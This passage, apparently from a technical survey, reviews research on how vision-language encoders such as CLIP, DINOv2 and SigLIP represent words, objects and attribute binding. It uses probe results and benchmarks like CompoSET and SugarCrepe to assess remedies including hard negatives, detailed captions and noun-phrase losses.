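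Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that training on captions made it easier to recover information already in DINOv3-H, though they can't rule out that the model learned something new. Consistent with their suggestion, DINOv3-H was the only one of the ten encoders that clearly organised words by meaning before the extra training, since they left out DINOv3-7B.

The photographs contained no writing, so the encoders had no chance to connect a printed word with a caption that repeats it. We therefore can't conclude from the other nine that captions don't teach encoders what written words mean. The experiment shows that captions can't make up for an inability to read when the pictures contain no writing. Repeating it with photographs of signs, labels and book covers would test the more important possibility, that captions teach encoders what written words mean when the pictures do contain writing.

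### Shared units without paired captions

These tests used whole vectors, and a word and an object can produce vectors that point in similar directions without any single unit responding to both. The best evidence on whether single units do so without captions comes from a different kind of network. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) started from the idea that images and text describe the same world, which is similar to an assumption of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They passed images and text through the same layers in alternating batches and gave the network no information about which text belonged to which image. Each kind of input had its own first and last layers, so only the shared layers in between connected them.

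They looked for shared units using 690 clips from television shows, each with the words spoken in it and a label for whether the speaker was being sarcastic. For every unit in the shared layers, they calculated the correlation between its activation for the video and its activation for the words. Several units had correlations well above the highest in an untrained network, and these correlations grew during training. On sincere clips, many reached 0.6 to 0.8. They were lower on sarcastic clips, where people's expressions often don't match their words.

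Gupta and colleagues call these multimodal neurons, after the units in CLIP, but the evidence is much weaker. A correlation shows that a unit's activation for the video varies with its activation for the words, but not what the unit responds to. Nobody has shown that one of these units responds to a particular person or thing in both pictures and writing. Some of the units they highlight have negative correlations, so their activation for the words falls as their activation for the video rises. That may be useful to the network, but it differs from CLIP's Spider-Man unit, which responds to both pictures and writing.

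The text also has to be about the same things as the images. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on one labelled photograph per scene category, and it reached 34.2% accuracy. Adding descriptions of the scene categories raised accuracy to 41.8%, while adding text about cars raised it only to 35.3%. The descriptions and photographs shared the same category labels, so the labels linked the words to the right kind of picture even though no description belonged to a particular photograph.

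Of the three abilities, connecting words with objects is the one the evidence ties most closely to captions, though captions seem to make it easier to learn rather than make it possible. CLIP-B connects names with objects more reliably than any image-only encoder tested, despite being much smaller than the ones that come close. The clearest single units that respond to both a name and its object also come from CLIP, perhaps partly because researchers have looked hardest there. Sorting images by how strongly they activate each unit of DINOv3-H, as Goh and colleagues did with CLIP, would be a simple way to check whether it has a Spider-Man unit too.

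## Whether binding is missing from the image vector or lost in the comparison with text

CLIP's trouble with swapped captions could arise because the image vector doesn't represent which colour belongs to which object, or because the comparison with text doesn't use that information. Fixing the first problem requires retraining the image encoder, but a small change to the comparison might fix the second.

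An invented example shows the difference. Suppose red, blue, cube and sphere each have their own coordinate, in that order, and a scene's vector is the sum of the vectors for everything in it. A red cube and a blue sphere then give

$$(1,0,0,0)+(0,0,1,0)+(0,1,0,0)+(0,0,0,1)=(1,1,1,1)$$

A blue cube and a red sphere give the same sum, so nothing that reads this vector can tell the two scenes apart.

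A product of color and shape values can distinguish the two scenes. Red and cube get the value 1, blue and sphere get the value −1, and each object adds the product of its two values to a fifth coordinate. The red cube adds 1 × 1 = 1 and the blue sphere adds (−1) × (−1) = 1, so their scene becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 2). The blue cube and the red sphere add −1 each, so their scene becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, −2). A linear probe can now separate the scenes by the sign of the last number.

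The comparison with text can still fail, for example, if the text encoder puts its product in a sixth coordinate, which the image encoder leaves at zero.

| Similarity to the picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 0) | "red cube, blue sphere" | "blue cube, red sphere" |
|---|---|---|
| Text vectors as they are, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, ±2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After moving the sixth text coordinate to the fifth place | 1.0 | 0.0 |

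Both encoders represent the pairing perfectly, but the captions still get equal similarity scores. If CLIP resembles this case, probes on its image vectors should recover the pairing, and a linear map on the text vectors should fix the comparison. If CLIP's image vectors resemble the plain sum, both the probes and the linear map should fail.

### Reading each object's colour from the vector

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, ran both tests on computer-generated scenes with two objects. The CLEVR scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The PUG:SPAR scenes contain pairs of animals, but the left animal is always blue or covered in grass and the right one is always red or made of stone, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. The researchers therefore made PUG:SPARE, which has twelve animals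 in eight colours and no link between colour and position.

They trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object, such as one that predicts the colour of the cube. The test scenes contained new combinations of objects. For example, a brown cube might appear next to a red cylinder only in the test, although brown cubes had appeared next to other objects in training.

| Accuracy (%) | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
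|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, right or swapped caption (guessing 50) | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Linear probes on image vectors | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Linear probes on text vectors | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Guessing, for the probes | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

CLIP barely does better than guessing at choosing a caption. The 56% is only a slight exception, since other splits of the CLEVR scenes gave 49% and 58%. The probes, however, almost always find the right colour. Results were similar for two smaller CLIP encoders, where the probes scored 90% to 98% on images. In more crowded scenes, with up to ten objects, probe accuracy fell to around 60% for image vectors but stayed above 80% for text vectors.

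### How much a list of colours would give away

Chance accuracy among eight colours is too low a baseline for these probes, because a probe could beat it without any information about binding. If an image vector only listed the colours in the scene, a probe could still narrow the answer to at most two and guess. Two CLEVR objects have the same colour one time in eight, so the probe's accuracy would be 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56%. On PUG:SPARE, where the colours always differ, it would be 50%. CLIP's 96% and 95% are far above these baselines, which is evidence for binding in its image vectors.

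As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to predict only how much of each colour a scene contains, which doesn't require pairing colours with objects. Linear probes on the resulting vectors reached 66% for images and 85% for text on CLEVR. The researchers conclude that a long vector alone isn't enough for a probe to recover binding, and that CLIP's encoders must contain something the control lacks.

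That seems right for images. But both control scores are above 56%, so the control encoders are not true bags of words. They retained some information about pairings even though their training never rewarded it, much as the random networks of Kutluozen and colleagues retained other properties. A probe score of 66%, or even 85% for text, is therefore no evidence that training taught an encoder to bind.

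A follow-up by the same group, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), supports this caution. It reports how often a linear probe ranked both of a scene's objects above all the absent ones. The probe succeeded for 71% of scenes with an untrained image encoder. With CLIP, it succeeded for 96% in one analysis and 88% in another. Training clearly helps, but the probe achieves most of this score without it.

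Koishigarina and colleagues got cleaner evidence from a search task. They used pictures full of green spheres and red cubes, half of which also contained a single red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of the colours and shapes in the picture is nearly the same with or without it. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors could tell whether the red sphere was present more than 80% of the time, with up to 35 objects in the picture. CLIP was at chance when it had to choose between captions. An untrained network was also at chance, which rules out the explanation that the classifier could succeed with any long vector.

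Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, nevertheless look for the cause inside the image encoder. They showed CLIP 500 pictures of simple shapes and found units that respond to several features, such as circles, squares and the colour pink. They report that features sharing more units also had closer, more easily confused image vectors, but they call the correlation weak. It also concerns confusing one feature with another, whereas a binding error attaches the right features to the wrong objects.

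### A linear map on the text vectors

To test the comparison itself, Koishigarina and colleagues froze both encoders and inserted one matrix A between them:

$$s(\text{image},\text{caption})=f_{\text{image}}^{\top}\,A\,f_{\text{text}}$$

The matrix starts as the identity, so CLIP is unchanged before training. It is then trained with a contrastive loss, using captions with swapped attributes as hard negatives. The image vectors stay the same, so the matrix can't add any information to them.

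Accuracy on new combinations rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The cosine similarity between the directions learned by the image and text probes was between 0.09 and 0.20 before the mapping, and between 0.65 and 0.78 after it. Like the invented pair, CLIP's two encoders therefore each represent the pairing mostly in directions the other doesn't use.

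The hard negatives were mostly unnecessary here. With the smallest encoder on CLEVR, the map reached 85% without them and 83% with them. CLEVR has only 192 possible combinations, so an ordinary batch often happens to contain both a scene and the same scene with its attributes swapped. This supports the argument that CLIP's loss fails to reward binding because such pairs are rare in web data.

The results on photographs are harder to interpret. After training on COCO, the map raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%, on ARO's attribute test from 63% to 69%, and on its word-order test for COCO from 48% to 81%. The largest gain is on a test that GPT-2 can pass without seeing the pictures. The matrix can exploit the same weakness, because it can learn to lower the score of oddly worded captions for every image alike. The synthetic scenes don't have this problem, since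 a blue cube is as plausible as a red one. (The map also has a cost. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46%.)

A more serious limit appeared when the researchers used Lewis and colleagues' version of CLEVR, which tests models on pairs of colour and shape, perhaps brown cubes, that never occur in training. The map scored 1.29%, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP had scored 0.25%. Both scores are far below chance on this multiple-choice test, probably because training had taught the models to prefer familiar pairs. When every pair appeared somewhere in training, the map reached 94.3%. The linear map therefore apparently repairs the comparison only for objects it has been trained on.

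### Scene vectors as sums of object vectors

Uselis and colleagues tried to explain this limit by working out how CLIP builds the vector of a scene. They first averaged the image vectors of all scenes that contain a given object, such as a red lion, and used the result as that object's vector, u. They did the same for each separate concept, such as "red" or "lion". Then they checked how well sums of these averages reproduce the vector of a scene with two objects:

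$$f(x)\;\approx\;u_{\text{red lion}}+u_{\text{blue zebra}}\;\approx\;\left(u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{lion}}\right)+\left(u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{zebra}}\right)$$

The first approximation can preserve the pairing. The second can't, for the same reason as in the four-coordinate example.

| Share of the variation between scenes explained (%) | Sum of objects | Sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 84 | 71 |
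| CLIP, text | 92 | 84 |
| Untrained encoder, images | 53 | 34 |
| Untrained encoder, text | 69 | 56 |

Most of the difference between one scene's vector and another's therefore reflects which concepts the scenes contain, and treating the concepts as parts of objects accounts for another 8 to 13 points in CLIP. These figures use separate averages for the first and second object. With one average for both positions, the image figures drop to 75% for objects and 30% for concepts, so the share that depends on how concepts are paired is hard to estimate.

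Treating an image vector as a sum of object vectors is accurate enough to edit a scene. Subtracting the average vector for a red cube from a scene's vector and adding the one for a blue cube gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was almost always a real scene with a blue cube. But this worked for only 38% of CLEVR scenes in which the two objects shared a colour or shape.

In another experiment, Uselis and colleagues located the pairing by subtracting the concept averages from CLIP's image vectors and training new linear probes on what was left. Recognition of separate concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but recognition of whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. The probes could still recognise a red lion, for example, but not red things in general.

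### Combinations the encoder's pattern doesn't predict

An encoder could produce those leftovers by following a rule, like the product in the invented example, or by giving each object an arbitrary value of its own. A rule gives a value even for a blue sphere the encoder has never been shown. Probes can read both kinds of value. But if the image and text encoders each assign their own arbitrary values, a map that matches their values for red cubes doesn't help match their values for brown ones.

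To tell these apart, Uselis and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a scene's vector from a plain description of its colours and shapes. They left some objects out of the training and tested the network on scenes containing only those objects. They then applied linear probes, trained on the encoder's real vectors, to the predicted ones.

| Best accuracy on scenes of unseen objects (%) | Separate concepts | Whole objects |
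|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97 | 17 |
| DINOv2, images | 100 | 10 |
| CLIP, text | 100 | 21 |

The predicted vectors nearly always contained the right colours and shapes but rarely the right objects. Larger networks didn't fix this, and two methods based on decision trees did worse. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP combines concepts in a complicated way that differs from one object to the next. This would also explain why the linear map failed on unseen pairs.

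A weakness of the test is that the image datasets have only 24 or 96 kinds of object, which are very few to learn a rule from, even if the encoder follows one. The researchers' synthetic models, described below, needed to see a larger share of the objects when there were fewer of them. Running the same prediction test on an encoder known to follow a rule, with only 24 or 96 kinds of object, would show how strongly the low scores count as evidence against a rule.

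### What DINO's failure says about captions

DINOv2, which was not trained on captions, does slightly worse than CLIP on this test. A linear probe for whole objects in real CLEVR images scores about the same on both, with 93% for CLIP and 92% for DINOv2. If training an encoder to match images with captions kept it from learning a general rule for binding, DINOv2 should have done better than CLIP.

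It seems more likely that neither kind of training gives an encoder much reason to learn the rule. DINO learns to match views of the same photograph, and it presumably rarely has to distinguish a photograph from one with the same colours on different objects. If so, the argument about captions also applies to image-only training.

This weakens the third view without refuting it. Caption training still looks like a missed opportunity, because a caption can state which object is red and CLIP's loss makes little use of that information. CLIP's image and text encoders also represent pairings in different directions, a problem that can't arise in an encoder trained without text. But captions no longer look like the reason that image vectors lack a general rule. The comparison isn't matched, since CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different images. Repeating it on the two Web-SSL series would be a much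 better test.

### The argument that no shared space can work

If the trouble were geometric, no training data could fix it. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that a space like CLIP's can't represent the basic contents of images and also represent binding, even with perfect encoders. They make similar arguments about spatial relations and negation. The argument about binding has four steps:

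1. Every image and every caption is a vector of length 1, and cosine similarity is the only comparison.
2. A picture of two objects should be close to both of them and far from everything else. The vector that does this best points in the direction of the sum of the two object vectors.
3. Changing an object's colour should move its vector only a little, because a red car is still more like a black car than like a ball. Kang and colleagues assume that this small shift points towards the vector for the colour word and has the same size for both objects.
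4. Adding up the parts then gives the same vector for both pairings.

In symbols, let i(x) be the vector for a picture of object x, t(a) the vector for the word for attribute a, and δ, p and q small numbers. Apart from a scaling factor, a picture in which x has attribute a and y has attribute b gets

$$i(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

and exchanging a and b changes nothing.

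The second step agrees well with what Uselis and colleagues measured. The problem is the third step, which Kang and colleagues themselves call a "strong assumption". It amounts to assuming that a red cube's vector is the sum of a cube part and a red part. Such a sum is already a bag of words, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

This assumption doesn't follow from their requirements, as a variant of the invented example shows. In the variant, shapes count double and each object adds only half its product to the fifth coordinate.

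| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 0, 2, 0, 0.5) |
| Blue cube | (0, 1, 2, 0, −0.5) |
| Red sphere | (1, 0, 0, 2, −0.5) |
| Red cube and blue sphere | (1, 1, 2, 2, 1) |
| Blue cube and red sphere | (1, 1, 2, 2, −1) |

The red cube has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the blue cube and 0.14 to the red sphere, so objects of the same shape stay close together. Pictures with something red are closer to the word "red", at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), than pictures without. Each scene is the exact sum of its objects, as the second step requires, and the similarity between the two scenes is 0.82 instead of 1. The space therefore represents both the contents and the pairing.

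Kang and colleagues do consider other shifts, by adding random noise to the colour's direction. They report that the vectors for the two pairings remain almost the same. But their own requirement is only that the two vectors differ, and a product term isn't noise, because it takes the same value every time the same colour meets the same shape. (Their arguments about positions and negation rest on other steps, which this example doesn't test.)

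### Synthetic models that learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues show that training can produce such a space. They trained pairs of transformers, one for scenes and one for queries, from scratch with a contrastive loss. As in CLIP, each input became a single vector, and the vectors were compared only by cosine similarity. The scenes were strings of symbols listing up to two objects, and each object combined several values, such as one of 50 colours and one of 50 shapes.

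The researchers trained the models on some of the possible objects and built the test scenes entirely from the rest. The models had to score the objects in a scene above those produced by swapping their values. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to train on about half of them to do this well. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000 objects, the largest setting, accuracy went from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used for training rose from 30% to 40%. The models also recognised separate concepts, so one space can support both abilities, contrary to what Kang and colleagues argued.

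The vectors of these successful models follow a simple pattern. Small neural networks could predict them for unseen objects, which had failed for CLIP. The researchers also fitted explicit formulas, of which the simplest two are

$$\text{additive:}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{k}u_{k,c_{ik}}\qquad\qquad \text{with products:}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{k}u_{k,c_{ik}}+\sum_{i}\prod_{k}v_{i,k,c_{ik}}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the value of concept k for object i, such as the colour of the first object, and u and v are learned vectors. The product multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The additive formula predicted the concepts but not the objects. Formulas that included products predicted both, and a version that multiplies across both objects worked best. Across about 500 trained models, those that did better on unseen objects also fitted this version better. When applied to CLIP and DINOv2, this version recovered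 the concepts but almost none of the objects.

These models had training advantages that CLIP didn't. Their training included questions about single objects as well as separate concepts, and used objects with swapped values as wrong answers. Every permitted combination also appeared equally often, whereas web photographs show far more yellow bananas than blue ones. The experiments therefore show that the architecture and the comparison allow binding, but not that more web captions would produce it.

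Some encoders also succeeded when the task used pictures, which makes it less likely that success depended on the symbols. The pictures showed squares with borders, each square and each border had one of 50 colours, and some pictures had speckled noise and overlapping squares. Small networks and the product formula could again predict the pattern that the successful encoders followed.

### Binding in the patch vectors

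The patch vectors may carry more of the binding than the single vector for the whole image, because a patch covering part of a red cube shows both the cube's colour and part of its shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, compared the two kinds of vector using a definition of binding based on information theory.

Let O record which of all possible objects are in a scene, let F record which features are in it, and let Z be the encoder's output. Binding information is the amount by which Z reduces the uncertainty about O, in bits. A stricter version subtracts what Z reveals about the features, because a list of features already rules out many objects:

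$$B(Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z),\qquad B^{*}(Z)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

H stands for uncertainty and I for shared information, so B(Z) equals I(O;Z). The researchers use a trained probe's loss to estimate the remaining uncertainty. An imperfect probe has a higher loss than a perfect one would, so the estimated B(Z) is a lower limit on the true value, apart from sampling error.

The pictures show 18 objects, drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Specifying exactly which objects are present takes 39.9 bits of information, and DINOv2's features account for 7.0 of them.

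| Share of the information recovered (%) | Objects | Objects, beyond the list of features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Summary vector, deep network | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| Patch vectors, attention probe | 92.2 | 94.1 |

The patch vectors contain nearly all the information about which features belong together, and the summary vector contains about half of it or less. The attention probe learns which patches to use for each object, and when the object was present, the probe almost always put the most weight on a patch showing it. But Huang and colleagues give no figure for an untrained network. The objects didn't overlap, so keeping each patch's contents separate may account for much of the 92%.

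The linear probe's 0.8% matters for captions because, for an image vector of fixed length, cosine similarity with a caption is a weighted sum of the image vector's coordinates, just like a linear probe. If no linear probe can find the pairing, no caption vector can either, however good the text encoder is. There is therefore a third possibility besides the two explanations: the image vector contains the binding in a form that cosine similarity can't use. The success of the linear map shows that this isn't the case for CLIP's vectors for two objects. It may be the case for crowded scenes, although the 0.8% result comes from DINOv2.

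A quadratic probe does much better because it can use products of coordinates. Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted version that multiplies one reading of colour by one reading of shape and uses the same reading of "red" for every red object. It recovered about 39% of the information about objects, against 44.9% for the full version. That suggests more regularity than the lookup table Uselis and colleagues describe. But all 64 objects appeared in the probe's training, so the two results don't contradict each other. Training the restricted probe on 50 of the objects and testing it on the other 14 would show whether the regularity extends to new combinations.

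By the same measure, there is little sign that training on captions reduces binding. Huang and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 encoders of similar size, using the summary vector together with the average of the patch vectors. CLIP had more binding information beyond the features on three of four datasets (for example, 68.1% against 61.0% on CLEVR). On the fourth, which consists of photographs annotated with a mixture of common attributes, CLIP had less (39.9% against 47.0%), though a CLIP encoder with higher-resolution input nearly matched DINOv2.

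CLIP's own patch vectors also contain usable information about binding and position. Kang and colleagues compared every patch with every word of the caption and trained a small convolutional network to score the resulting table of similarities. On a version of CLEVR that tests binding, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 39.9%, where guessing gives 25%. On What's Up, which tests spatial prepositions, it rose from 30.5% to 63.7%. A small network that received only the two summary vectors stayed at chance on What's Up, which they take as support for their geometric argument. But Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map, which also uses only summary vectors, reached 54% on What's Up after training on half of the benchmark, so those vectors contain some information about position.

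Huang and colleagues point out that a trained probe may find pairings that the model's own later steps can't use, as happens when CLIP chooses between two captions.

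## Whether better captions or objectives repair binding

Each proposed remedy for weak binding also tests a possible cause. If the problem is that batches rarely contain captions with the same words in different combinations, adding such captions should help. If web captions leave out too much, more detailed ones should help. If the encoders already represent the pairing but the comparison between image and text vectors doesn't use it, as the linear map on text vectors suggested, changing how matches are scored should be enough.

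### Hard negatives and NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed a remedy along with their ARO tests. NegCLIP is a small CLIP model that they trained for five more passes over COCO, with harder batches:

1. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption. A caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water might come out with the zebra eating and the horse drinking.
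2. For each image, the program adds one of its three most similar images to the batch, along with that image's caption and an edited version of it.
3. Each image has to pick its own caption from all the real and edited captions. Each real caption has to pick its image. The edited captions pick nothing, because no image matches them.

The loss for image i becomes

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)+\sum_{j}\exp(\tilde s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

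where $\tilde s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image i and the edited version of caption j. Take the earlier batch of three pairs, in which an encoder that only lists contents had a loss of 0.013. Each edited caption has the same words as the original, so it gets the same similarity. The right caption's probability drops to just under one half, and the loss rises to 0.71.

The model can lower this loss by learning which object has which attribute, or its text encoder can learn to place odd captions far from every image. Training doesn't penalize the second approach, because an edited caption is never the right answer. This approach works for a caption about a horse that drinks grass, but not for "a blue cube and a red sphere", which is as plausible as the original.

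| ARO accuracy (%) | CLIP | More training, no hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, COCO (guessing 20) | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k (guessing 20) | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Attributes (guessing 50) | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Relations (guessing 50) | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| – "wearing" | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| – "on" | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| – "in front of" | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| – "behind" | 56 | 34 | 29 |
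| – "to the left of" | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| – "to the right of" | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The gains look much more like the second way than the first. They are largest on word-order tests, which GPT-2 can solve without the images. On left-versus-right tests, where both captions are equally plausible, NegCLIP still performs at chance.

The results for "behind" and "in front of" suggest a fixed preference for naming one object first. In most photographs of a man and a house, the man is in front. A model that always prefers captions starting with "the man" would get "in front of" right and "behind" wrong. The control model shows the same pattern, so the preference probably comes from COCO's captions, and the hard negatives didn't correct it.

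NegCLIP also got worse at ordinary classification. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a drop on ImageNet from 75% to 72%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in zero-shot accuracy, from 63.3% to 55.7%. The first pair of figures probably comes from linear probes, since 75% is too high for zero-shot use of this encoder. If so, the image vectors lost little of the information needed for classification, and most of the zero-shot drop came from matching images to text less accurately.

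### When the picture changes too

A general dislike of odd captions is of little use on CompoSET, where each caption is right for one of two nearly identical pictures. Delisle and Perona tested several training recipes on it. (In the table, B and H are encoder sizes, and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels.)

| CompoSET group score (%), guessing 16.7 | All edits | One colour changed | Two colours exchanged | Two materials exchanged |
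|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| NegCLIP-B/32 | 7.0 | 30.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| CLIP-B/16, two billion pairs | 7.8 | 29.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| CLIP-H/14, two billion pairs | 8.4 | 28.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 10.2 | 37.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP 2-B/16 | 11.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 13.5 | 39.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| SigLIP 2, 400 million parameters | 13.9 | 36.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
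| DreamLIP-B/16 | 13.7 | 52.4 | 18.6 | 3.0 |

Delisle and Perona conclude that hard-negative captions don't help once the pictures change as well, because NegCLIP scores 7.0%, less than the 7.8% of an ordinary CLIP trained on more data. But NegCLIP started from CLIP-B/32, which scores 4.4%, so the extra training raised its score by more than half. Some of that gain may come from training on COCO rather than from the hard negatives, since they didn't test the control model trained without hard negatives.

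Their conclusion does hold for binding. NegCLIP gained 10 points when one colour was changed but only 1 point, well within the margin of error, when two colours were swapped. This is a poor result for a model trained largely to reject swapped captions.

CLoVe, another encoder trained with hard negatives, shows that a single benchmark can be misleading. It has the highest SugarCrepe score of all 22 encoders (84.9%) but scores only 5.5% on CompoSET. It also has the lowest score on SugarCrepe++, which gives each image two differently worded correct captions and requires the encoder to score both above an incorrect one. CLoVe scores 56.1% there, against 65.5% for CLIP-B/32. It seems to have become better at rejecting incorrect captions but worse at accepting unfamiliar correct ones.

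More data and larger encoders don't fix binding either. CLIP-B/16 and the much larger CLIP-H/14, both trained on two billion pairs, scored 17.2% and 26.1% on changed actions, but the score on swapped colours stayed below 2%.

### Detailed captions and DreamLIP

In *DreamLIP*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the captions instead. They had a multimodal language model write a short caption and a long one for each of 30 million web images, then split the long caption into sentences. At each training step, they drew several texts at random from among these sentences, the short caption and the original web caption, and trained the image vector to match each one.

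A second loss connects sentences to parts of the picture. For each sentence j, the program compares the sentence's vector with every patch vector, ignores the patches with low similarity, and averages the rest into a region vector $\hat v_{ij}$. The loss for that sentence is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\hat v_{ij},t_{ij})/\tau)}{\sum_{n}\exp(\cos(\hat v_{in},t_{ij})/\tau)}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the sentence's vector and the sum runs over the regions of the same picture. Suppose one sentence describes a red kettle and another a blue towel. The kettle's region then has to match the kettle sentence better than the towel's region does. A list of the whole picture's contents can't achieve this, because both regions belong to the same picture. But telling a kettle from a towel is enough, so this loss doesn't strictly require the encoder to bind the colours.

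With the new recipe, DreamLIP did much better than an ordinary CLIP trained on the same 30 million images with their web captions. It found a correct caption for 58.3% of COCO images, compared with 35.0% for the ordinary CLIP and 53.7% for a CLIP trained on 400 million images.

On CompoSET, DreamLIP scored 13.7%, almost matching the top score of 13.9% from the 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion examples drawn from 10 billion images. DreamLIP made 32 passes over about 1/300 as many images, for a total of about 1/40 as many examples. DreamLIP also did no worse with long captions (13.7%) than with short ones (13.1%), while SigLIP 2 fell from 14.6% with short captions to 12.4% with long ones.

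Two results together are good evidence that DreamLIP's similarities contain information about which object has which colour. DreamLIP leads on exchanged colours with 18.6%, but this doesn't by itself prove that it binds them, because the margin of error runs from 14.3% to 22.9% and includes the 16.7% expected from random similarities. It also scores 61.0% on ColorSwap, a separate benchmark of exchanged colours with the same scoring and chance level, where the next best encoder scores 45.0%.

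The improvement doesn't extend much beyond colour. DreamLIP scores 3.0% on exchanged materials, no better than SigLIP-B/16, and 0.3% on exchanged positions. It is also far behind SigLIP 2 when an object is replaced (8.3% against 29.7%) or a person's action is changed (17.5% against 48.8%). Detailed captions written by a language model probably mention colours more often than materials, which would explain the pattern. Counting mentions of each in the training captions would be an easy check.

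These results suggest that caption content matters more than scale, at least for colour, which fits Santurkar and colleagues' finding that descriptive captions can replace many images. They aren't conclusive, because the model that wrote the captions had learned from far more data, and DreamLIP changed the loss along with the captions. Separating these effects would require running CompoSET on the ordinary CLIP trained on the same 30 million images, and on a version of DreamLIP without the region loss.

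### Short phrases instead of hard negatives

Pham and colleagues agree that an encoder can match long captions using only a list of objects and attributes, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Their method, C2LIP, breaks captions into noun phrases such as "a red couch". They argue that a list isn't enough to match this phrase to the right picture, because many pictures contain a couch and something red. This is true only when the batch contains another picture with a couch. In most batches, "couch" alone will probably identify the right picture, though colour should still matter more often than it does for a full caption.

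C2LIP adds two losses to SigLIP's. The first trains the image vector to match every noun phrase in the caption. The second uses each phrase's vector to select patches by attention and trains their average to match the phrase. The researchers hope that this teaches binding in the patch vectors before the encoder combines them into one. They consider the combining step the other cause of the problem and say it completely loses the associations between attributes and nouns. That claim is too strong, because linear probes recovered pairings well from CLIP's image vectors for scenes with two objects.

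They trained SigLIP-B/16 further for five passes over the about 3 million images in Conceptual Captions, using short captions from DreamLIP. As a control, they trained the same encoder on the same captions with only its usual loss.

| Accuracy (%), all B/16 | SigLIP | Control | C2LIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 65.8 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 71.9 |
| SugarCrepe, added words | 86.5 | 87.9 | 94.2 | 89.0 |
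| SugarCrepe++, swapped words | 48.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| SugarCrepe++, swapped words, text only | 34.7 | 36.6 | 44.2 | 42.0 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.1 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 78.5 |

C2LIP beats the control by 3.4 and 5.4 points on swapped words, without using any hard negatives. It scores 2.4 points lower than the control on ImageNet, a much smaller drop than NegCLIP's. Pham and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the narrower training data, but the control used the same data and lost only 0.2 points.

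C2LIP gains 6.3 points on SugarCrepe's added-word test, more than on its swapped-word test, although rejecting added words doesn't require binding. SugarCrepe makes the wrong captions in this test by adding a phrase, so they are longer than the right ones. Training on short phrases might have taught C2LIP to prefer shorter captions.

The text-only row comes from a test without pictures that checks whether the two right captions are closer to each other than to the wrong one. C2LIP's gain of 7.6 points over the control shows that its text encoder changed considerably. To find out whether the image encoder changed too, the researchers froze it and attached it to a language model using LLaVA's training recipe, which removes C2LIP's text encoder from the test.

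| Average accuracy (%) | SigLIP | C2LIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, dual encoder | 79.5 | 86.3 | 6.8 |
| SugarCrepe, image encoder in LLaVA | 83.5 | 83.9 | 0.4 |
| SugarCrepe++, dual encoder | 63.5 | 69.9 | 6.4 |
| SugarCrepe++, image encoder in LLaVA | 68.1 | 69.7 | 1.6 |

Most of the gain disappears when the image encoder is tested in LLaVA, which suggests that the gain came from the text encoder or from the alignment between the two encoders. But LLaVA receives the patch vectors, which may already have contained most of the pairings, so this test could miss an improvement in the single image vector. The small remaining gain could also come from the extra training data, because the comparison is with the original SigLIP, not the control.

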